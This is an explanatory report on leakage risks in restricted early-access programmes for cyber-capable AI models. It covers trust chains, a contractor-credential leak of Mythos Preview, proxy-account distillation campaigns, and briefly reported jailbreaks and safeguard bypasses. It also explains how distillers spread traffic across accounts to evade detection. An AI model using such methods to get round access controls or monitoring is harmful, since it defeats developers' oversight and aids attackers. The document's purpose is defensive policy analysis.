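# Transitive Trust and Onward Leakage in Restricted Early Access to Powerful AI Models

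## How restricted early access works

In restricted early access, a developer lets selected organisations use an AI model before, or instead of, releasing it to the public. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all began launching their strongest cybersecurity models this way. The developer checks an organisation, approves it as a partner, and gives its staff a model, or a less guarded version of a model, that the public cannot use.

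Partners have affiliates (parent, subsidiary and sister companies), they hire contractors, and many serve clients. A developer may end up trusting one of these outsiders only because a partner vouches for it or gives it access, which is called transitive trust. This can lead to a harm called onward leakage, in which someone the developer never approved uses the model or its sensitive outputs through a partner.

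### Why developers hold models back

A model that can find software flaws for defenders to patch can also find them for attackers to exploit. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April announcement of its first large restricted-access programme, described a model called Claude Mythos Preview that had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

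Anthropic's case for holding the model back was largely about time. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and it wanted the makers of widely used software to fix what they could before then. It also lacked safeguards strong and precise enough to stop attackers while admitting ordinary users, and knew of no other developer that had them. One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for organisations that already had Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

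Anthropic still splits access between Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, and Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the two are the same underlying model, so a partner may have only the public model with some of its blocks removed.

The difference between general and restricted models is still large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported an internal test of how often models complete advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol for approved security teams, completed 95.0%. The test measures whether a model complies more than how skilled it is, and Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on a separate test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. But an unapproved user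 would mainly want a model that complies.

Developers also restrict early access for reasons other than danger. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to, and said at the time that such a process should not become the long-term default. Companies can also have a commercial motive. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a way to control the most capable cyber models while still selling them, which leaves AI companies helping to decide which defenders get the best tools. If access is a competitive advantage, a partner's affiliates and clients have ordinary business reasons to want it too.

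### How a partner uses the model

A trained model consists of its weights, the large set of numbers that training has adjusted. The weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud provider runs, and partners do not receive them. A partner sends text to the model over the internet and gets text back. People do this through an app, while software uses an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another.

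The developer grants approval to an organisation account, which is its record of a customer, with administrators and a bill. An account does not always correspond to one company. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for its main scheme, states that a company's Claude app account and developer console account count as separate organisations, and that approval of one does not carry over to the other.

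Each customer on the shared service has a tenant, a separate account space with its own users, keys and logs. Administrators can divide a tenant into smaller units, which Anthropic calls workspaces and OpenAI calls projects, and turn on the restricted model in only some of them.

A seat is a place for one user. A credential is anything that proves the right to use the service. One kind is an API key, a long secret string that a program sends with each request. The key identifies the account or project it belongs to but not the person using it, so a colleague, a contractor or a thief who copies a working key looks much like its owner unless the developer adds other checks.

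Many large customers buy through a cloud reseller, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that offers the developer's model on its own platform and handles the accounts and billing itself. Glasswing partners could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API or through any of those three. A reseller adds a second set of accounts, which the developer has to match to the organisation it approved.

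OpenAI combines several controls to restrict access to GPT-6 Cyber. According to its help page, the partner's organisation first needs approval for the model, and OpenAI verifies the organisation's security setup. An account owner then enables the restricted tier for a project. An API request must use that project's key, name both the model and the tier, and come from an internet address on an approved list. These conditions establish which account, project and network a request came from, but not who wrote the program that sent it or for whom.

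A developer can later review only the traffic it stores. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring. Some customers instead have zero data retention, meaning the developer does not store their prompts and outputs. Customers who already had this arrangement can keep it for Mythos 5.2 if they are eligible.

### The programmes in December 2026

Anthropic opened Project Glasswing on 7 April with 11 named outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, a total it put at roughly 50. In June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*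 (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. Many of the June partners are vendors whose code other organisations rely on, so Anthropic deliberately selected companies with many outside ties.

Since 6 October the main route has been the Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers of access and takes applications from security teams and individuals. Glasswing members move into the most permissive tier. A parallel Life Sciences Verification Program covers biology. The count of about 200 partners dates from the summer and is no longer current. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, which is too many to vet the way one vets 50.

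OpenAI chose broad access earlier. In April, it planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and to focus more on verifying users than on limiting what models can do, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The programme is now called Daybreak. Its Blue tier reduces refusals on some general models for verified defenders, while its Red tier adds specialised models and accepts applications only from organisations. GPT-6 Cyber, launched on 5 November, requires further approval, and Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a small number of customers would have it at first.

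GPT-5.6, by contrast, was restricted only briefly before a general release. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to what its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with the US government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number at around 20 companies and said the government had approved them. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that by 8 July the White House had cleared the launch and OpenAI was due to release the models the next day. A borrowed login to GPT-5.6 would have given an outsider access about two weeks early, whereas one to Mythos gives access to something the public may never get, which makes programmes like the one for Mythos much more attractive targets.

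Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot limited to governments and trusted partners, with a first restricted model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Google launched the full programme on 2 September with a newer model and more than 650 partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Google runs background checks on applicant organisations. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, it also requires them to confine the model to their internal security teams and track which employees use it.

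### An access chain, link by link

Suppose a software company wins approval and buys a restricted model through a cloud platform. Its subsidiary, which runs the group's security consultancy, starts using the same account. The subsidiary brings in a contractor for a busy month, and the contractor tests the systems of a hospital that has hired the consultancy. The chain runs:

Developer → cloud provider → partner → affiliate → contractor → client

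The table sets out which of these links the developer checks, using Anthropic's published procedure.

| Link | What passes along it | Does the developer check? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to cloud provider | The hosted model | Yes, it chooses the provider and contracts with it |
| Cloud provider to partner | An account with the restricted model switched on | Yes, it verifies the business and has an administrator prove control of the cloud account |
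| Partner to affiliate | Seats or keys in the partner's account | Only if the affiliate applies for itself |
| Affiliate to contractor | A login or a key | Only if the contractor's firm applies for itself |
| Contractor to client | Findings and reports | It reviews the service, not each client |

The top two links in the access chain get close scrutiny. An applicant gives its legal name, address and registration number, and a partner on a cloud platform must connect its account there before applying. Below the partner, the developer relies mostly on rules. Anthropic asks each organisation to apply separately and tells partners that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. For client work, it approves each service separately. The application covers how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, but does not require a customer list.

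The partner's administrators, rather than the developer, choose the individual users. They can add users after approval without applying again, but in the two more permissive tiers they may add only members of the team named in the application. An administrator may see nothing odd in giving a seat to a subsidiary's engineer, since the two share an office and a corporate email system.

OpenAI forbids resale, proxying and downstream access under ordinary Daybreak approval. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a separate OpenAI scheme for client work. Consultancies such as Accenture, IBM and KPMG, and vendors such as Cisco and CrowdStrike, can use the models in services and products for their customers, but only the approved partner can access the model itself. These rules are sensible, but a developer that relies on a rule against sharing learns of a breach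 only if somebody reports it or it shows up in the traffic.

### What can leak

**Live use** is the most direct form of leakage. An unapproved person sends prompts to the restricted model and gets answers through a shared login, a copied key or a product that passes requests along. That person can use the model for any task the safeguards still allow. The developer can close that route by cancelling the credential or suspending the account.

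**Outputs** are harder to take back. By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and an attacker can use the description of a flaw until someone fixes it. For many of its own unpatched findings, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the details now. OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel of one popular operating system that could let an intruder gain higher privileges, and that OpenAI was still working on disclosure and repair. A finding like that can leave a partner in an email or a contractor's notes, without anyone sharing a credential. Suspending the account afterwards doesn't stop an attacker from using the finding, so the flaw has to be patched.

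It is also hard to separate leakage of outputs from normal business, because a consultancy's clients pay to receive its findings. For such services, Anthropic lets the partner give clients finished work that its staff have reviewed, but clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

**Material for training a copy** consists of a large number of prompts and answers from the restricted model. Someone can train another model to imitate those answers, a technique called distillation. Any single answer may be harmless, but together they can transfer some of the restricted model's ability to a model that the developer does not control. That second model still works after the account is cancelled. Collecting this much material usually takes sustained access, so it leaves more of a trail in the traffic than forwarding one report does.

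Theft of the weights is a different problem, because a thief who copies them from the developer's or the cloud provider's systems can run the model with no monitoring and no account to suspend. Vetting partners does little to prevent this, since the partners never hold the weights. For defences against such theft, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model listed stricter isolation of its systems and encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights.

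## Why trust weakens along a chain of partners

If a developer trusts a partner and the partner trusts a contractor, that does not necessarily mean the developer can trust the contractor. Computer security researchers have disputed that inference since at least the 1990s, because they face the same problem whenever one system vouches for another.

### Reliance passes along the chain, trust does not

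In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) criticized the rule that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C. They objected that it lets B add to the parties A trusts without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. Under this rule, a developer trusts a partner's contractor as soon as the partner gives the contractor a login, even if nobody has told the developer that the contractor exists.

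*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) separates trust from reliance. If A relies on B, and B relies on C, then A relies on C, whether A knows it or not. So a partner's careless contractor can harm the developer. Trust, however, involves choosing to accept a risk, and the developer made that choice only about the partner.

Under Christianson's definition, A trusts B about a statement X if A believes X whenever A believes that B says X. Extending this trust to C fails at the step where A hears C say X and infers that B, who trusts C, would believe X too. That inference holds only if C would say the same thing to B as to A.

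In one counterexample to transitive trust, Carol holds a backup of Bob's secret key and is about to lose power while Bob is offline. She could broadcast the key so that Bob can still get it, or destroy it so that nobody else can. Bob has instructed her to destroy it, but Alice has never seen those instructions. Carol destroys the key, then gives Alice a fake one to pass on to Bob. Bob knows that this message means the key is gone, but Alice thinks she has seen the real key. Carol has deceived Alice while serving Bob faithfully, and Bob has told Alice nothing false. Similarly, a contractor can break the developer's rules by doing exactly what a partner asks.

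When trust passes along automatically, one party may also have to trust many others. Christianson describes a hierarchy of authorities that vouch for one another's cryptographic keys, in which a user who wants one stranger's key must trust every authority. A developer that let its partners vouch for others, who could then vouch for more, would similarly have to trust everyone who could vouch.

The remedy is to reduce the need for trust. If A can check C's work directly, A can rely on it without having to trust C. For instance, a developer that ties a login to a known person and device no longer has to take the partner's word for who is using that login.

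### Intentions, security and judgement of others

A developer needs to know whether a partner means well, can keep intruders out, and chooses other people well. The third is the one that matters for onward leakage. A bank might have excellent security and no wish to misuse a model, yet hire a careless testing firm.

Vetting mostly covers an organisation's intentions and security, so more of it doesn't help much with the organisation's choice of contractors, even if a government does the vetting. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists would need US government approval, though a White House official called companies' participation voluntary. Such approval would add a second check to the link between developer and partner but wouldn't change the later links.

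An honest recommendation based on real experience can also mislead the person who receives it. In another of Christianson's examples, Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always serviced his car well. But Carol is attracted to Bob and has been giving him special treatment, so Alice gets a worse deal.

*The transitivity of trust*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that people behave better when they expect to keep dealing with each other, so trustworthiness belongs partly to a relationship rather than to a person. Someone who recommends a friend has mostly seen how that friend treats them, and overestimates how well the friend will treat a stranger. Similarly, a contractor who depends on a partner for next year's work has good reason to please the partner but much less reason to care about a developer it has never dealt with, so even a sincere reference from the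 partner may be too generous.

### Second-hand trust in numbers

Subjective logic, a form of probability calculus associated with the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, is one way to calculate how trust declines. It splits an opinion into belief (*b*), disbelief (*d*) and uncertainty (*u*), which add up to 1. Disbelief reflects evidence against someone, while uncertainty reflects a lack of evidence.

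Suppose the developer's opinion of the partner as a judge of others is (*b*₁, *d*₁, *u*₁), and the partner's opinion of an affiliate is (*b*₂, *d*₂, *u*₂). Jøsang's discounting rule gives the developer this second-hand opinion of the affiliate:

- belief = *b*₁ × *b*₂
- disbelief = *b*₁ × *d*₂
- uncertainty = *d*₁ + *u*₁ + *b*₁ × *u*₂

The developer accepts the partner's view only as far as it trusts the partner's judgement. It treats the rest as uncertainty, because a bad judge's opinion is not evidence either way.

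In the example below, the developer has a belief of 0.9 in the partner and no disbelief. The partner vouches for an affiliate with an opinion of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the affiliate vouches for a contractor with the same figures.

| Developer's opinion of | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Affiliate, on the partner's word | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
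| Contractor, on the affiliate's word | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

Belief falls by more than a third over two steps, but disbelief stays below 0.1. The developer has learned almost nothing bad about the contractor, but it knows much less. This lack of knowledge is more a reason to check the contractor directly than to refuse it access.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on how contractors usually behave. Subjective logic turns an opinion into a single probability by multiplying the uncertainty by the base rate, here the proportion of contractors who normally follow the rules, and adding the result to the belief. For the contractor in the table, this gives a probability of about 89% if the base rate is 90%, and about 75% if it is 50%.

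The discounting rule is one of several that Jøsang proposed, and it requires the opinions along the chain to be independent. It probably overstates how trustworthy the contractor is, because it discounts each reference only for doubts about the referee. More importantly, it works only if the partner gives the developer an opinion. When a partner shares a login without telling the developer, the developer has no opinion to put into the formula, and this is the situation Christianson and Harbison objected to.

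### How small risks add up

Even if every user is very reliable, a large programme has a lot of users. Let *p* be the probability that one person leaks access in a year. That person doesn't leak with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* people act independently, none of them leaks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this to programmes of 50 and 200 partners, with 25 users at each. All of these inputs are illustrative.

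| Yearly chance that one user leaks | 50 partners (1,250 users) | 200 partners (5,000 users) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 71% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 12% | 39% |

The larger programme would average about five leaks a year at 0.1% and one every two years at 0.01%. Affiliates and contractors who share the partners' logins increase *n* by an amount the developer doesn't know.

Real figures for *p* are hard to find. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used the same expression as the yearly rate in a longer model of how long a large group can keep a secret. Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The estimates ranged from about 4 in a million to 245 in a million per person per year. With 5,000 users, the formula above gives a yearly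 chance of a leak from 2% to 71%.

The comparison is loose. Grimes deliberately kept the estimates low, for example by counting all 30,000 NSA staff as people who knew about the surveillance, when far fewer probably did. Lending a colleague a login is also a much smaller step than exposing a government programme, as the NSA contractor Edward Snowden did, so *p* for AI access could easily be higher. On the other hand, all three cases are secrets that got out, and leaving out secrets that were kept makes leaks look more common than they are. Because the inputs are so uncertain, the formula is better for comparing a small programme with a large one than for predicting whether either will leak.

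The formula for independent risks also fails when partners share a vendor. Suppose each of 200 partners has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year. If those risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 87%, and an average of two partners leak each year. Now suppose the whole risk comes from one testing firm that holds logins for all 200, and intruders have a 1% chance of breaking into it each year. The average is still two partners a year, but all 200 leak together in one year out of 100, on average, and none leak in the other years. The formula therefore overstates how often leaks happen and understates how many partners can leak at once. Real programmes probably have many small separate risks and a few large shared ones. A developer that vets partners one at a time would have trouble seeing the shared risks, because each partner's application shows only its own use of the vendor.

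### What a leak costs

The harm from leaks depends on who gets access and for how long, as well as on the number of leaks. An engineer at a partner's subsidiary who borrows a seat to scan the subsidiary's own code may be doing just what the developer hoped partners would do, while a ransomware gang with the same seat could do serious harm. A thief has far less time to search for flaws if the developer cancels a stolen key within a day than if it takes six months to notice the theft.

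The harm from leaked access also depends on what the outsider could have used instead. Once anyone can download a comparable model, an attacker gains little from a login to the restricted one.

In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would catch up within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. It also warned that they could release their models without safeguards against misuse. At least one comparable model came sooner, in August, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about four months after Mythos Preview was announced. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it. Anthropic's researchers concluded that comparable models "have now arrived". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits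 on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

Other measurements put open-weight models a little further back. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is early 2026, slightly before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, came out in June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found its cyber skills similar to those of a Claude model from February, as did the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On AISI's longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched a model from the previous November. Overall, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a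 lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The "many other companies" part of Anthropic's forecast is harder to judge. OpenAI and Google had strong cyber models by December, but they restricted their most permissive versions too. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation but could not complete the hardest exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The first dangerous rival arrived sooner than Anthropic forecast, but the company may still be right about the rest.

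If the lag stays at four to seven months, a leaked login to a particular model loses most of its value in about half a year. A shorter window also leaves less time for a leak. With 5,000 users and a yearly *p* of 0.01%, the chance of at least one leak is 39% over a year and 22% over six months. But developers keep replacing their restricted models. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, so a forgotten login at one of them could have become more valuable in June.

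### The case for accepting some leakage

If attackers will soon have a comparable model, keeping defenders out leaves them less time to prepare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its June partners, a major attack on the partner could affect more than 100 million people. A software maker that waits three months for approval loses three months of a head start that may last only six. On this view, a developer should admit defenders quickly and accept that some unapproved people will get access, since most people who borrow a colleague's login are not criminals. After Kimi K3 came out, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, made a broader complaint about restriction, saying "The rest of the world won't play by our rules", as quoted by The Next Web.

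There is some evidence that defenders respond when these capabilities spread. A run of critical vulnerabilities was disclosed in October 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, guessed that work to patch the internet had accelerated behind the scenes, and took reports of overstretched incident responders as a sign that the system was working. That is an informed guess, and the same events could equally support the argument for a longer head start.

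The main reply is that finding flaws protects nobody until users install the fixes. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching what the models find. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it points to the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped to users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model worked backwards from the fixes to an attack that could read a visitor's files and steal saved passwords as soon as a web page loaded. It compromised six recent releases of Firefox. More defenders with better models will produce more fixes, and each one gives attackers this kind of opportunity until users receive the update.

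The case for wider access is a reason to approve more organisations, not to tolerate users nobody approved. A subsidiary with a good reason to use the model can apply for itself. Leakage gives access to whoever has contact with a careless partner, and attackers will try harder to get access this way than legitimate users such as hospitals will.

Approving more organisations also has a limit. At the scale Anthropic expects demand to reach, say 200,000 organisations with 25 users each, a yearly *p* of 0.01% implies about 500 leaks a year. Careful choice of partners can't make a programme of that size leakproof. Its developer would have to find and close leaks quickly, or give most defenders a public model with strong safeguards and keep the restricted one for a much smaller group. The second option looks more realistic than it did in June, because the simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's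 safeguards failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models when Fasano and colleagues tried them. But safeguards also block legitimate work, such as building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, so some defenders would still want the restricted model.

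## Contractor accounts, shared logins and resold access

The best-documented leak of a restricted model began on the day its developer announced the model. Other evidence comes from ordinary AI accounts, stolen keys and password habits in hospitals. This evidence explains fairly well how people get access they shouldn't have, but it is much weaker on how often they get it through vetted partners.

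### The Mythos Preview leak of April 2026

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a handful of people in a private Discord group started using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. They had access before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend US civilian networks, according to Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026). Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group had been using the model regularly in the two weeks between.

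One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group got in with that person's credentials. According to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026), the group made an educated guess about where Anthropic was hosting the new model, based on how it had named the addresses of earlier models. Part of the group's knowledge came from information about Anthropic's past practices that other people had leaked after breaching Mercor, an AI training start-up (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*).

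If this account is right, the contractor's login worked on a model whose address its holder had to guess. That suggests the model was protected partly by the secrecy of its address, when a permission check should have protected it. Mercor's part is also worrying, because a leaked naming convention looks harmless but is useful only to someone who already has a login.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". Citizen Digital's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026) described this environment as a computer system reserved for outside vendors. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond its vendors or affected its own systems. This offers limited reassurance, because the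 vendor environment already gave the group the model, so it had no need to reach Anthropic's own systems.

The evidence that the group had access is strong. Bloomberg spoke to a person familiar with the matter, viewed documents and screenshots, and watched a live demonstration. How the group used the model is less certain, because the public account depends largely on that one unnamed person. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group avoided cyberattacks and stuck to harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Its members were apparently enthusiasts who liked hunting for unreleased models.

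The reports left several questions open:

- whether the contractor's credentials were ever meant to cover Mythos Preview
- whether the group could reach other unreleased models
- whether anyone else had used the same route
- when Anthropic cut the access off

Heise online's *Anthropic's dangerous AI Mythos* reported that Anthropic allegedly had not noticed the group before the press did. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published.

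The leak came through a contractor working for Anthropic itself, not through a Glasswing partner, so perfect vetting of Apple, Microsoft and the rest would not have prevented it. But trust passed along in the same way. Anthropic trusted a firm, the firm trusted an employee, and the employee let in some friends. A developer listing everyone who can reach a restricted model has to include its own suppliers, some of whom get access before any partner does.

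David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Leaks are generally more likely when more people have access, but that doesn't explain this case, in which one well-placed contractor was enough for a leak on the first day.

Lindner's further conclusion, that China must already have got in if a random online group could, goes too far. A state has more resources than a chat group, but this group had an insider, and nobody has shown that a state had one too. In June the news site Semafor reported that the US government suspected a China-linked group of using a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, against Anthropic's new Fable 5. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was unclear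 what evidence the government had, and that Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. Even if the suspicion was correct, it concerned a jailbreak of a publicly available model, not a leaked login to a restricted one.

### Where these leaks fit among the known risks

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, ran a taskforce on the security of giving outsiders access to AI models. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), sets out seven categories of risk. The report covers outside evaluators, the same type of firm that employed the contractor in the Mythos case, rather than customers, but most of the categories also apply to partners.

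| Category | What happens | An example from the taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation | OpenAI's suspicion in 2025 that DeepSeek had distilled its models |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | US charges against a former Google employee over AI trade secrets |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model or its safety controls | WormGPT, a criminal tool built on an open model |
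| Safety bypass | Someone gets around the safeguards with crafted inputs | EchoLeak, a flaw that made Microsoft's Copilot reveal private data |
| Credential compromise | Someone obtains a third party's credentials and uses them | Theft of access tokens from the Drift chatbot |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals the model or sensitive information about it | The spread of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 |
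| Access persistence | A third party's access outlasts its authorised period and someone exploits it | A contractor's folder left open online |

The taskforce treats weaponisation, meaning real-world harm done with the model, as a possible result of any of the seven categories rather than as a separate one.

Because partners never hold the weights, credential compromise and access persistence are the risks that matter most for them. Hurel and colleagues call both risks cross-cutting because they make other risks worse. For example, someone with a stolen login can try distillation or a jailbreak.

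The Mythos leak falls under credential compromise, which includes compromise by an insider. According to the published accounts, nobody had to steal the contractor's login. Training staff to spot fake emails doesn't stop an employee from sharing access on purpose.

The taxonomy describes what could go wrong but doesn't estimate how often it does. Hurel and colleagues built it, with support from Google, from three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in all. They acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. Several of their examples, including WormGPT, didn't involve third-party access at all.

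LLaMA is the oldest prominent case that resembles today's leaks. In February 2023, Meta gave the model, including its weights, to researchers it had approved. The full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could download it. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure and attribute it to human and technical errors and weak protection. That describes Meta's part in the leak reasonably well, but it was also onward leakage, because somebody uploaded the files and Meta couldn't control where they went after it shared them.

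After its model weights leaked in 2023, Meta had no way to revoke access to them. The equivalent leak today is of a login or key, which the developer can cancel. This is a large improvement, but it depends on somebody finding the leak.

### Fake accounts and proxy resellers

The largest numbers concern companies that Anthropic doesn't serve. It sells no commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a Chinese AI company that wants Claude's answers has to use somebody else's account.

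In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to collect training material for their own models. In June, it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to US senators and White House officials. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story, gave the letter's figures.

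| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 below |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds, part of the 24,000 below |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 below |
| All three, disclosed in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

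The companies in the February disclosure bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude and other models without permission. A proxy service opens many accounts under false pretences and passes its customers' requests through them. The customers never sign up with Anthropic, so Anthropic sees only the proxy's accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, spread across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned an account, the network opened another. It also mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect.

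Spreading traffic across many accounts helps each one look ordinary. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day for 45 days. Across 25,000 accounts, that is roughly 26 a day each, which one busy programmer could easily send. The real traffic was probably less even, but suspicious patterns can still be easier to see across the network than in a single account. Anthropic described variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

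Anthropic was highly confident about who was behind the February campaigns. It matched IP addresses and technical details of the requests, and some other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. Details of the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff there, and the timing of the MiniMax campaign fitted the company's product plans.

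Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic published its conclusions rather than the underlying records. Anthropic also had a policy interest in the findings, which it used to argue for the export controls on advanced chips it had long supported. None of the three companies named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba, which was also accused, did not immediately answer Reuters. The accusations are detailed enough to be credible, particularly about the existence of the accounts, but a count of exchanges can't establish how much the copied answers improved the rival models.

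OpenAI has made similar complaints about DeepSeek. In 2025 it said that DeepSeek might have used large-scale automated querying to distil its models. Hurel and colleagues note that this was an allegation of API misuse, not of a break-in. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had been used to get around its restrictions, with methods including third-party routers that hid where requests came from.

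All these campaigns used accounts opened under false pretences, not leaks through vetted partners, and the ones in the February disclosure took place before Mythos Preview was announced. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, the Alibaba campaign targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, the ability to plan and carry out tasks with many steps. These are among Claude's most commercially valuable skills, and both security teams and attackers would want them.

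Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, because fraudsters most often exploited these routes to create fake accounts. A restricted programme for verified defenders is an obvious next target, and the pressure will grow as developers try to admit thousands of organisations instead of 50.

Demand also shifts quickly to new models. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A reseller with a working login to Mythos 5.2 would probably find buyers quickly.

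The third is how small a useful campaign can be. Nobody could hide 25,000 fake accounts in a programme with 200 partners, but the DeepSeek operation involved about 150,000 exchanges. Spread over three months, that is fewer than 1,700 a day, and a partner running automated agents over a large body of code might legitimately send that many. Someone with one good partner account could therefore collect a similar amount of material without an obvious jump in volume. To detect this, developers would have to monitor what each customer's requests contain and how they are organised.

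### Stolen keys and keys left in public code

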